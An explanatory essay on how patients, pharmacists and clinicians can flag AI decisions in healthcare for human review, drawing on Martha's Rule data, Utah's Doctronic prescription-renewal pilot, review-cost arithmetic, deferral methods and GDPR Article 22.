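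A parent who says yes may also be worried about something else. Erin Mills, who led the study, says in Healthed's *Is a parent's instinct more powerful than objective metrics?* that staff generally need a follow-up question and some clinical judgement to find out whether the concern is about deterioration. Her team is now studying adults, including older people and patients from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds. Adults usually speak for themselves, and serious illness can leave them confused or too tired to notice that they are getting worse, so the results for parents may not apply to them.

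An AI can use a parent's worry if staff record it next to the vital signs, but not if nobody writes it down. *Patients', Relatives' and Healthcare Professionals' Experiences and Perceptions of Raising Concerns* studied 12 seriously deteriorating patients in 2019, before Martha's Rule. Only one patient's notes recorded a concern from a relative. An AI reading those notes would have learned almost nothing about what the families had noticed.

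### Who calls under Martha's Rule

NHS England compares the patients in deterioration calls with everyone who received inpatient care in 2024–25:

| Patients | Share of inpatient care | Share of deterioration calls |
|---|---|---|
| White | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| Asian or Asian British | 7.9% | 8.4% |
| Black or Black British | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Mixed ethnicity | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Other ethnic groups | 2.9% | 2.0% |
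| From the most deprived fifth of areas | 21.3% | 25.8% |
| From the least deprived fifth of areas | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The differences for Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity patients were not statistically significant. Patients from other ethnic groups appeared in the calls about 30% less often than expected from their share of inpatient care.

Patients from the poorest areas appeared in the calls more often than expected, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they can use the phone line as easily as others. They may be sicker when they reach hospital, so their share of calls could still be too low for their level of need. The hospitals that joined first received most of the calls and may serve poorer areas than average, which could also explain the higher share.

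About 4% of the deterioration calls between June 2025 and March 2026 concerned patients whose recorded language was not English. NHS England has no matching figure for all inpatients, so we can't tell whether 4% is low. The report gives no breakdown by education. An early evaluation at three hospitals, summarised by Penningtons Manches Cooper, found that the hospitals needed to make more people aware of the rule and make it easier to use for those who find it hard to speak up.

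### From a true report to an AI error

A patient can correctly report getting worse even when the AI's decision was right. Suppose an AI assesses a man with a cough on Monday and advises him to stay at home, as a doctor would have done. On Wednesday he reports that he is short of breath. Someone now needs to see him quickly, but his report isn't evidence that the AI made a mistake on Monday. A service that counted it as an error would underestimate the AI's accuracy and overestimate how well patients detect its mistakes.

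A symptom may also be unrelated to what the AI assessed. If a patient tells the retinal service that her sight has become cloudy, she may have a cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens. She needs an examination, but the AI may still have been right that her retina shows no diabetic disease.

These reports cover a patient's history or condition, not how well the AI read a scan. A patient who feels well has nothing to report if the AI misses an early cancer, so even good questions can find only some errors. Suppose 40 of the retinal AI's 500 errors affect patients with an eye operation missing from their records, and another 60 affect patients who have noticed a change in their sight. If all 100 patients reported these facts and a specialist then reviewed their photographs correctly, the service would find 20% of the AI's errors.

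## How a flag should send a case to a reviewer

In January 2026, Utah began letting patients renew prescriptions through an AI system from Doctronic. A patient proves who she is, photographs her old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. The software also checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of what pharmacies have dispensed. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

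State and federal law don't strictly allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah agreed not to enforce its own rules during the pilot, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### What the Utah agreement promises

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets patients request review by a human physician at any point in the renewal process (Schedule B, part 3B). The company must present this option clearly throughout. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send any of these renewals to a Doctronic physician. The software must itself escalate a case that is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication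 from the medicine.

A pharmacist's request for human review is a flag. A patient's request is a self-flag if it comes after the AI's decision, and closer to an opt-out if it comes before. The doctor who first prescribed the drug is poorly placed to flag a renewal because they may not know about it. Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

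Part 3C sets out three phases, in which physicians check fewer and fewer decisions:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a separate quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported, citing Politico, that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The number refers instead to patients in the signed agreement and in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients averages little more than one per drug. Phase one could end before physicians have reviewed any renewals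 of some drugs, although the state also requires evidence of consistent safety before phase two begins.

### The first five months

Utah published its first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Accounts differ on whether physicians agreed with 91% or 97% of the recommended renewals, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains both figures. The first physician to review a case agreed with the AI 91% of the time. A second physician looked at the cases where the first wanted more information, and counting agreement by either physician raises the figure to 97%.

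Out of 1,000 requests, these percentages would give roughly the following:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated, and the physician found this appropriate | 193 |
| AI escalated, and the physician found this overly cautious | 87 |

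The 91% figure is the fairer measure of agreement. The second physician saw only cases in which the first had doubted the AI, so this review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second review of the 655 approvals might have raised doubts about some of them.

The first physician judged that 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more information, and the AI escalated 193 of them (75%). If we count a doubt about a recommended renewal only when the second physician shared it, the AI escalated 90% of the requests that needed more information.

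The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention that she was pregnant, the AI and both physicians could miss it. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the board's chair raised this problem in May, noting that patients may leave out parts of their history, intentionally or not. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, reports that Utah has since started an independent evaluation.

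Fierce Healthcare's account of the results does not include the number of requests by patients or pharmacists. Under the agreement, the rates of these requests become benchmarks only in phase two. Phase one would have been a better time to start counting them, because physicians were already reviewing every case. The state could have compared flagged cases with unflagged ones and calculated the flags' sensitivity, false-flag rate and predictive value without any extra reviews.

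The planned benchmarks also measure only how often people ask for a physician, not how often the AI was wrong when they did. If requests fall, patients may be having fewer problems with the AI, or they may be unable to find the button for requesting a physician.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They objected that the board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They also argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

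The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. It also listed the right of patients and pharmacists to request a physician among the safeguards, but gave no figure for how often they used it. The reply is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't show that the pilot will be safe once physicians stop checking every renewal in advance.

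After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities.

The board ratified its letter unanimously in May and voted to meet the AI office. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

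The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, and in October Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every renewal. By early November, the state had kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from its list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more health pilots that Utah has approved, including another for prescription refills.

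### Whether one flag is enough

In Utah, one request from a patient or pharmacist is enough to bring in a physician. A service with more flags than it can handle might be tempted to review a result only after two people flag it.

Suppose that technicians at the imaginary retinal service also flag results. They flag 20% of the AI's errors and 2% of its correct decisions, compared with 30% and 5% for patients, and the two groups flag independently of each other. Out of 10,000 cases, 500 of them wrong, the two rules would give:

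| Rule | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review if either person flags | 876 | 220 | 25% |
| Review only if both flag | 40 | 30 | 76% |

The stricter rule has three times the predictive value but leaves 190 more errors unreviewed. It also discards many flags that only one person could have raised. For example, the technician can't second the woman's doubt about her repaired retina if he doesn't know about the operation.

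The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposes a similar rule for refills of three drugs that raise the risk of bleeding. Before each refill, the system would ask the patient about signs of bleeding, new painkillers such as ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. This makes sense because a bleed can be very dangerous, and the pharmacy record may not show any of this information.

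Staff can sort flags by the reason given, and not every flag needs a full specialist review. If a patient says she blinked, a technician can take another photograph. If she mentions an operation, staff can check whether the maker's instructions exclude her and send the case to a specialist. If there is no reason given, a doctor might look at the case briefly. But only someone with the authority to change the decision should be able to dismiss a flag.

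### What happens while the flag waits

A service also has to decide whether the AI's decision takes effect before the reviewer reviews it. Pausing every flagged decision could be dangerous. If a patient flags the renewal of a blood-pressure drug and the pharmacy holds the prescription, she may run out of tablets.

The safest arrangement while a case awaits review depends on which mistake would do more harm in that time. At the retinal service, a flagged all-clear should become provisional, since waiting two days for a doctor to confirm a twelve-month interval does the patient almost no harm. If she flags a referral, the service should keep her appointment until the reviewer decides, because cancelling it too early may lose her place in the queue.

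Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of many medicines without a prescriber's approval, either for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed, according to the memorandum. This could serve as an interim arrangement while a flagged prescription awaits review. It would suit a patient who is worried about whether her dose is still right, but not one on a blood thinner who reports blood in her urine. Both continuing and stopping the drug could harm that patient, so she needs to speak to a clinician the same day.

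### Who reviews, and what they see first

The reviewer needs the skill to judge the case and a way to obtain facts that the AI didn't have. The ophthalmologist in the retinal example sends for the surgical notes. With only the photographs, he might repeat the AI's mistake even if he were better at reading them than the AI.

The reviewer should also be free to disagree with the AI. In Utah, patients' and pharmacists' requests go to physicians who work with the company whose software they are judging. The company has an interest in results that show its AI can work with less supervision, though this doesn't mean the physicians' reviews are biased. One of the newer pilots, which uses Nolla Health's AI to prescribe acne creams and gels, partly addresses this problem. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of the AI's prescriptions, according to HealthDay.

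The reviewer should record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. In the experiments on heart sounds and skin conditions, judging first didn't clearly improve final accuracy, so a service shouldn't rely on it to prevent automation bias. But the record shows whether the reviewer agreed with the AI independently or changed their mind after seeing its answer.

The reviewer needs to see the facts that the patient supplied. A service can present them as part of the history, without stating that the patient distrusts the result. If the reviewer then disagrees with the AI, a second specialist could settle the case. In Utah, the second physician reviewed only disagreements. To estimate how often reviewers wrongly agree with the AI, a service also has to send a second reviewer some of the cases where the first reviewer agreed with it.

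### Which flags go first

The retinal service's 625 flags a year amount to two or three each working day. If a doctor reads them in the order they arrive, an urgent one might wait behind several that aren't urgent.

The order of review should depend on how soon a patient could be harmed, as well as on the probability that the AI was wrong. Suppose one patient has a 24% chance of a wrong grade but early disease that will hardly change in a month. Another has only a 5% chance of a wrong grade, but she reports a dark curtain across her vision, which can mean her retina is detaching. The second patient should go first, since she could lose her sight within days. In fact, she needs an urgent eye examination whatever the AI's grade, so the service shouldn't put her message in a queue for disputed results.

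The service also shouldn't order the queue by the AI's own risk score. A patient flags a result because the AI may have misjudged her. If the AI wrongly rated her as low-risk, she would end up at the back of the queue.

The form could ask a few questions about sudden changes in vision, pain and recent injury, and a "yes" to any of them would alert a clinician immediately. Other flags could go into a queue with a maximum waiting time. Schedule B requires immediate attention for urgent cases that Doctronic's monitoring software detects, but part 3B sets no deadline for answering a patient's request.

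### What to tell the person who flagged

The woman with the repaired retina should get an immediate reply that tells her when to expect an answer, whether her all-clear still stands in the meantime, and which symptoms need urgent care. If the reply doesn't list those symptoms, she might wait for the review even if her sight gets worse.

After the review, the patient needs to know who looked at her case, what information they used and what they decided. "A specialist has confirmed your result" could mean that the ophthalmologist read her surgical notes or only glanced at the AI's grade. It would be more useful to tell her that he compared the photographs with the notes from her operation and still wants to examine the eye.

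Clinicians need this feedback too, to learn which of their doubts were justified. But a nurse shouldn't be told only about her mistaken flags, because she might stop flagging even if reviewers find errors in one in four of the cases she flags. She should know how often reviewers find errors after flags like hers.

### When a review is worth its cost

A reviewer can correct an AI's error, but can also replace a correct decision with a wrong one. A review is therefore worthwhile if

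PV·r·L > c + (1−PV)·h·H.

PV is the predictive value of the flag, r is the chance that the reviewer corrects an error, and L is the harm the error would have done. On the other side, c is the cost of the review, h is the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct decision, and H is the harm of doing so. L, c and H must be in the same units.

Of the retinal service's 625 flagged results, 150 are wrong and 475 are correct. If r is 80% and h is 5%, the reviewers correct 120 errors and make about 24 new ones. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the net benefit equals preventing about 96 errors, or about 0.15 errors per review. The reviews are then worthwhile as long as the burden of each is less than about 15% of the harm of one error.

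With the same reviewers, the net benefit disappears if the flags' predictive value falls below about 6%, even if reviews are free. This could happen after the upgrade to an AI that is wrong in only 1% of cases. Patients would then raise 525 flags, 30 of which identify errors. The reviewers would correct 24 errors but introduce about 25 new ones. A more accurate AI therefore needs more careful reviewers, or at least a second opinion before anyone changes its decision.

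The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. Suppose that missing eye disease is 20 times as harmful as making a needless referral, and that r and h stay the same:

| What the patient flags | Harm if the AI is wrong (L) | Harm if the reviewer spoils a correct decision (H) | Predictive value needed, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An all-clear | 20 | 1 | 0.3% |
| A referral | 1 | 20 | 56% |

Flagged all-clears are worth reviewing even if patients are nearly always mistaken, provided reviews are cheap enough. A flagged referral is different because the reviewer might cancel an appointment the patient needs. The service could let the reviewer explain or speed up a referral but leave the specialist who examines the eye to decide whether the referral was necessary.

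Predictive value also varies between kinds of flag. Suppose half of the 625 flags mention a relevant fact, and 40% of those identify an error, compared with 8% of the others. Together the flags still identify 150 errors. If harms are equal, reviewers prevent a net harm equivalent to 91 errors by reviewing the first half, but only about 6 by reviewing the second. Applying the rule to all flags at once would hide this difference.

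The service should also check a random sample of unflagged cases to detect errors that people don't flag. A 2% sample of the 9,375 unflagged results would mean about 188 reviews a year, and about 7 of those results would be wrong. By the same arithmetic as before, these reviews would introduce more errors than they fixed unless the service got a second opinion before changing any decision.

One year's sample is too small to estimate the sensitivity of flags well, but it could reveal a large problem. If the error rate among unflagged results rose from under 4% to 10%, the sample should contain about 19 errors.

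### Adding flags to the AI's own escalation

Flags can work alongside software that automatically passes cases to a person. The simplest method is selective prediction, in which a model gives an answer only when its confidence exceeds a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces errors among the cases the model answers but leaves more cases for people.

Selective prediction ignores how well people do on the cases it passes to them. A photograph may be so dark that neither the AI nor the ophthalmologist can grade it. Learning to defer takes the person's ability into account as well. In the basic version, the system passes case x to a clinician if

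P(clinician is right | x) > P(AI is right | x).

The designers estimate both probabilities from past cases. They can also subtract a penalty for the clinician's time, so that the system defers only if the expected gain exceeds that penalty.

CoDoC, a system from Google researchers, learns when to defer to a clinician without any change to the diagnostic AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023). CoDoC needs only the AI's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the correct diagnosis for each past case. From these it learns the score ranges in which clinicians did better than the AI.

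In a test on past UK breast-screening data, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%, without missing more cancers, compared with the usual process, in which two readers examine each mammogram and an arbitrator may settle disagreements. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of five commercial AI systems. These were reanalyses of old cases, so they don't show how clinicians would behave if they knew the AI had passed them only certain patients.

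In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), Jabbour and colleagues asked 259 clinicians to diagnose hospital patients and choose treatments. Accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% when clinicians saw inaccurate AI predictions, and 64% when the system withheld those predictions and told clinicians it had done so. Withholding the inaccurate predictions therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the estimates are uncertain by about ten points either way.

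But when the clinicians knew that the AI had abstained, they made different mistakes, missing 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than when no AI was involved. Some may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong. A reviewer should therefore know why a case was escalated. "The photograph is too dark to grade" is less likely to mislead than "no AI result".

None of these methods can respond to a fact that the software never receives. CoDoC would keep the woman's all-clear if the AI had usually been right in past cases with the same confidence score. A service could instead combine her flag with the AI's estimate of its chance of error. The retinal patients' flags multiply the odds of an error by six, so a flag would raise a 1% chance of error to 5.7% and a 4% chance to 20%. The service can then review every case whose chance of error is above a chosen level, whether or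 not the patient flagged it.

This calculation assumes that patients' flags add the same information at every level of AI confidence. It would overstate the risk at Northside, where patients mostly flag blur that the software has already detected. It would understate the risk for the woman with the repaired retina, because the developers never tested the AI's confidence on eyes like hers. A case should therefore go to a reviewer when a fact about the patient falls outside the limits of the AI's testing, however confident the AI is.

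### Why asking the same model again is not a review

A service that tries to save money by asking the AI to reconsider each flagged case may get the same error again if the model has the same photographs and no new facts. If the model changes its answer because the patient objected, the new answer may reflect the objection more than the photographs.

*Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (2026) found that clinicians' input could make language models' answers better or worse, depending on whether the input was right. A model's agreement with a doctor is therefore not independent confirmation if the model was given her opinion first.

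Suppose a model reverses half of its flagged decisions, whether or not they were right. On the 625 flags, it would correct 75 errors and spoil about 238 correct decisions. In the review rule, r and h are then both 50%, so if the harms are equal, the review does more good than harm only if more than half of the flagged decisions are wrong. A human reviewer is useful because r is much higher than h. A service that wants to use a model as the reviewer would have to show that this is also true of the model.

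Running the AI again can be sensible if the patient supplies a new fact. If a record omitted a penicillin allergy, staff should correct the record and ask for a new recommendation. The result is a new decision based on better information, and the patient may still want a person to check it.

Doctronic's safeguards include a language model that reviews every patient interaction. This model may detect that the first model did not account for a symptom the patient mentioned, but it can't detect a symptom she left out, whereas a physician who calls her can ask about other symptoms.

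### When flags should stop the whole system

Reviewers who handle flags one at a time may correct many wrong results without learning what caused them. Suppose the retinal service has 20 clinics of equal size. Each sees about 42 patients a month and normally gets two or three flags. A new camera at one clinic then raises the AI's error rate there from 5% to 30%.

The service could investigate a clinic when its monthly count of flags reaches a set number. Alternatively, it could count only the flags in which reviewers confirmed an error. If patients keep flagging wrong and correct results at the same rates as before, and reviewers judge every flag correctly, these triggers would perform as follows:

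| Monthly trigger at one clinic | False alarms a year across all 20 clinics | Chance of detecting the faulty camera in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more flags | About 4 | 27% |
| 9 or more flags | About 0.4 | 8% |
| 4 or more confirmed errors | About 1 | 52% |

A trigger based on confirmed errors detects the fault more often than a trigger set at seven flags, and raises fewer false alarms. But it is slower if reviews take weeks, and even the best of these triggers misses the fault in the first month nearly half the time. The service should therefore also compare clinics by camera model, software version and type of patient, and use its random sample to look for errors that patients can't notice.

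One flag can justify a wider investigation. The woman's request shows that the service gave an AI result to someone the maker's instructions exclude. If the clinic never asks about eye surgery, other patients who have had it have probably received AI results too. The service should look for them without waiting for more complaints.

Hospitals already have a forum for this kind of inquiry, the morbidity and mortality conference, where clinicians discuss deaths and complications to find out what went wrong and how to prevent it from happening again. A September 2026 proposal for "AI Morbidity and Mortality" review would apply this practice to AI. At the retinal service, such a meeting could bring together the ophthalmologist who corrected the results, the technician who installed the camera and an engineer who knows the software. They could compare the errors, including some from patients who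 never raised a flag, and decide whether the cause was the camera, the software or the way the clinic selected its patients.

The service shouldn't wait for the meeting if the AI may be harming patients. It could switch off the AI at the affected clinic and have doctors read the clinic's roughly 42 sets of photographs a month. Switching it off at all 20 clinics would mean reading more than 800 sets a month, which might delay care for patients with serious disease. That could still be the right choice if the fault affected every clinic. Whoever decides needs the authority to act at once, and the service needs enough doctors on call to take over.

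Utah can restrict its pilot in the same way by removing individual drugs, and either the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time. The state also says it can modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic fails to meet safety benchmarks. But Schedule B sets neither a minimum rate of agreement between physicians and the AI nor a number of confirmed errors at which renewals must stop. If the state set those figures before phase two, the company and the medical board would know what would count as failure.

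## Whether a flag should secure review even when it predicts errors poorly

If the retinal patients' flags find errors no better than random checks would, a manager who cares only about finding errors could remove the flag button and have doctors check a random sample instead. The woman with the repaired retina might still object that she wanted a doctor to look at her own photographs, which the sample might not include.

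Her objection can be set out as an argument:

1. A person subject to a consequential decision is owed a hearing, meaning a chance to put her case to someone who will consider it and answer her.
2. Only a human with the authority to change the decision can give her that hearing.
3. So a patient who asks for human review of an AI's decision about her is owed one, however rarely such requests identify errors.

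Neither premise is about how well a flag predicts errors. A tenant facing eviction gets a hearing even if most tenants who contest an eviction lose. The right to be an exception has a similar basis, since applying a rule can wrong someone even when the resulting decision is correct.

The premises imply that every patient is entitled to a hearing, including those who never ask. A request still matters because patients can waive a hearing they don't want, but a patient's silence counts as a waiver only if she knew she could ask. The argument also covers only flags that patients raise about their own cases. A technician who doubts a photograph isn't the person the decision affects, so only the errors his flag finds can justify the review.

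The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020) that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis. To do so, patients need to know how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the AI and health professionals. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they add a right to have the diagnosis checked. Ploug and colleagues argue in *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* (2025) that regulating AI systems according to their risk isn't enough without such rights. A system can meet every safety requirement and still give patients no way to question their results.

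### Whether a test result calls for a hearing

The first premise fits an insurer's refusal to pay better than a retinal grade, because the refusal is a decision against the patient and the grade is a finding about a photograph. Patients don't expect a hearing about similar findings, such as an automated blood cell count.

In *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) report on workshops where 31 people, including software developers, pathologists, legal experts and patient representatives, discussed an AI that examines cells from the oesophagus. The pathologists and developers pointed out that laboratories don't currently tell patients how they process slides, and some participants asked why AI should be different. Experts in ethics and law added that the NHS doesn't generally let patients choose how it analyses their samples.

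These are good reasons to let the laboratory choose its methods, but they don't show that it can ignore a patient who questions the result. An all-clear from the retinal AI means twelve months without seeing a specialist, which is serious if the grade is wrong. A blood count usually reaches a doctor whom the patient can question, while the AI's all-clear goes straight to her phone. The workshop participants themselves thought openness about AI matters most when errors occur, because it lets patients question a decision or seek a second opinion.

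A patient may also want an explanation rather than a new decision. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (Ursin, Timmermann and colleagues, 2021) lists eight things that patients should learn before an AI screens their eyes, including how the system learned from examples, the risk of false results and the right to a second opinion from a trained physician. But a doctor can't explain an individual IDx-DR result by pointing to the abnormal area, as a radiologist can with an X-ray. She can describe how the software works and how often it is wrong. To say anything about this patient's eye, she has to read the photograph herself, which is most of the work of a review.

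The service could ask patients whether they want an explanation, a review or both, but it shouldn't offer an explanation as a substitute for review. If a patient mentions an old operation while a call-centre worker is explaining her result, the worker must be able to pass the case to someone who can change the decision.

### Whether only a person can give one

Ploug and Holm don't accept the second premise for second opinions, because they argue that another, independent AI system could provide one. If the purpose of a hearing is a more reliable answer, they may be right. A system from a different maker, with different training data, might catch errors that the first one makes and that a tired ophthalmologist would miss. But it would also lack information about the woman's surgery unless someone entered it.

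A hearing is also meant to make someone responsible for the decision. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, traces this concern to the European data protection law of the 1990s. Its drafters wanted people to be able to influence decisions about them, and to stop human decision-makers from shifting responsibility to machines. A service could give a second AI the power to cancel an all-clear, but nobody could discipline the software for ignoring what the patient said. The second premise is therefore reasonable if a hearing requires someone who answers for the decision. That person could still use a second AI to help read the photograph.

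A reviewer who simply defers to the AI does not give the person who raised the flag a real hearing. Van Kolfschooten doubts that health professionals can meaningfully oversee many AI systems, because the systems are so complex and opaque that a reviewer may be unable to tell what went wrong or justify a change. Reviewers may also have legal reasons to agree with the AI. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *Docs' AI risk* that research with mock juries suggests doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice case.

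This is a serious objection to a review in which the reviewer sees only the AI's input and answer. It has less force when the patient supplies a fact, because the ophthalmologist can check it in her surgical notes without knowing how the software works. A service can also measure how much its reviewers defer to the AI. It could add old cases with known AI errors to their queue and count how many they correct. If reviewers confirm nearly all of the wrong answers, the service should stop telling patients that a doctor has checked their results, because a patient who believes that may ignore symptoms she would otherwise have reported.

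### Worse decisions and less time for other patients

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI may leave the patient worse off. Suppose 1,000 patients flag their results and the flags don't predict errors, so the AI is wrong in its usual 5% of these cases, or 50. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time would be wrong in 150. If her grade replaces the AI's, granting the patients' requests for review triples the number of errors.

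But a hearing doesn't have to work like that. Suppose the service keeps the AI's grade when the reviewer agrees and offers an eye examination when she doesn't. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's, the two disagree in about 185 cases:

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI right, reviewer wrong | 142.5 |
| AI wrong, reviewer right | 42.5 |
| Both wrong | 7.5 |
| Both right | 807.5 |

If the examinations settle every disagreement correctly, the review cuts the number of errors from 50 to about eight, even though the reviewer is less accurate than the AI. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because the AI and the reviewer may misread the same dark photographs and the reviewer may defer to the AI. The service would also have to examine more than 140 people whose results were already correct.

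Patients may have reasons to prefer a human even if that makes an error more likely. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), Ploug and Holm say that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis because of bias and opacity, the doctor's role in helping them act on their own values, and concern about medical AI's effects on society. A competent adult can refuse a test altogether, so it would be odd to deny her a less accurate one because it might harm her. But a right to refuse the AI doesn't oblige anyone to provide a doctor instead. Van Kolfschooten notes that the right to refuse is useless in practice if no alternative without AI is available.

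A doctor who reviews a flagged decision has less time for other people. One participant in workshops that Redrup Hill and colleagues ran thought a focus on choice could even be unethical in the NHS, given its more pressing problems. Ursin and colleagues accept that sending patients directly to an ophthalmologist would undermine the benefit of automated screening.

How serious this is depends on how many patients ask. Suppose that a doctor would need five minutes to read each patient's photographs and that a hearing takes fifteen. Automating 10,000 readings saves about 833 hours a year:

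| Patients who ask | Doctors' time for hearings | Share of the time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 156 hours | 19% |
| 3,000 | 750 hours | 90% |
| 10,000 | 2,500 hours | 300% |

With 625 requests, the hearings would take only part of the time that automation saves, leaving more than 670 hours for other patients. They would use up all the saved time if a third of patients asked for one. Since the service chose to remove the doctor from everyone's screening, it seems fair to expect it to spend some of that time answering patients who object.

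The patients who request a hearing may not be those who most need a doctor. Bell and colleagues found that people with less education were less likely to report serious mistakes in their medical notes, and these patients might also be less likely to request a hearing. A service that spent all its review time on requests could therefore give the most attention to its most confident patients. Services still need the checklist and the random sample to reach patients who would never make a request.

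Given these objections, the argument supports giving a patient who requests review an answer from someone who considers what she says and can change the decision. It doesn't entitle every patient to a specialist's full review or a different result. If a patient gives no reason and reports no symptoms, a doctor could look briefly at her photographs and write to her. The service can use the predictive value of flags like hers to help decide how much more to do.

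### What the law grants

Existing laws and proposals differ in who can trigger human review. The table covers the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, an Arizona law on health insurers, and three proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by November 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who can trigger review | Ground | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
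| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | The patient | A solely automated decision significantly affects her | Consider the case, with the power to confirm or change the decision |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | The person assigned to oversee the AI | That person's own judgement | Be able to disregard or reverse the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Tied to the same high-risk categories | The affected person, who can ask only for an explanation | A decision based on certain high-risk AI harms her, in her view | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
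| Arizona HB 2175 | In force since July 2026 | Nobody has to ask | An insurer plans to deny care as not medically necessary | Review the denial individually, using independent medical judgement |
| Right to Override Act | Senate bill, referred to committee in October 2025 | A health professional | An override is appropriate for the patient or legally necessary | No separate review: the professional decides |
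| Doctors Not AI Act | House bill, introduced in September 2026 | Nobody has to ask | An insurer plans to deny care as not medically necessary | Assess the patient's case independently |
| PATIENT AI Act | Senate discussion draft, October 2026 | The committee's announcement describes no patient trigger | None described | None described |

Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest to the argument for a hearing, because a patient can invoke it without showing that the AI is probably wrong. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a company that calculates credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice treated a score as itself a decision under the article, because banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

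Van Kolfschooten concludes that this reasoning could bring many medical AI systems within Article 22, but the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The retinal service's results probably qualify, because no doctor is involved. If a dermatologist reads a mole with an AI's help, whether the decision qualifies depends on whether her involvement is meaningful, which requires her to be competent and able to change the decision. A patient could argue that she always follows the software, but to prove it he would need records of how often she disagrees with it, which he is unlikely to have.

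The GDPR allows solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, the GDPR also requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the patient has at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. When a statute authorises the decision, that statute has to provide the safeguards, so a patient in a public screening programme might have to look in the statute for her right to a human reviewer.

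A patient who asks for human intervention wants a person to take part in the decision and needn't claim that the result is wrong, whereas a patient who contests the result says it is wrong or unjustified and expects the service to address her reasons. An ophthalmologist who rereads the photographs but ignores the patient's note about surgery has intervened without properly considering her challenge. Ursin and colleagues describe Article 22 as giving a right to a second opinion, but its text doesn't guarantee one from an independent doctor.

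The UK kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU. Data protection experts told Redrup Hill and colleagues in 2023 that it was unclear whether an AI's report on a tissue sample counted as a "decision". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since rewritten the UK's Article 22 but kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision.

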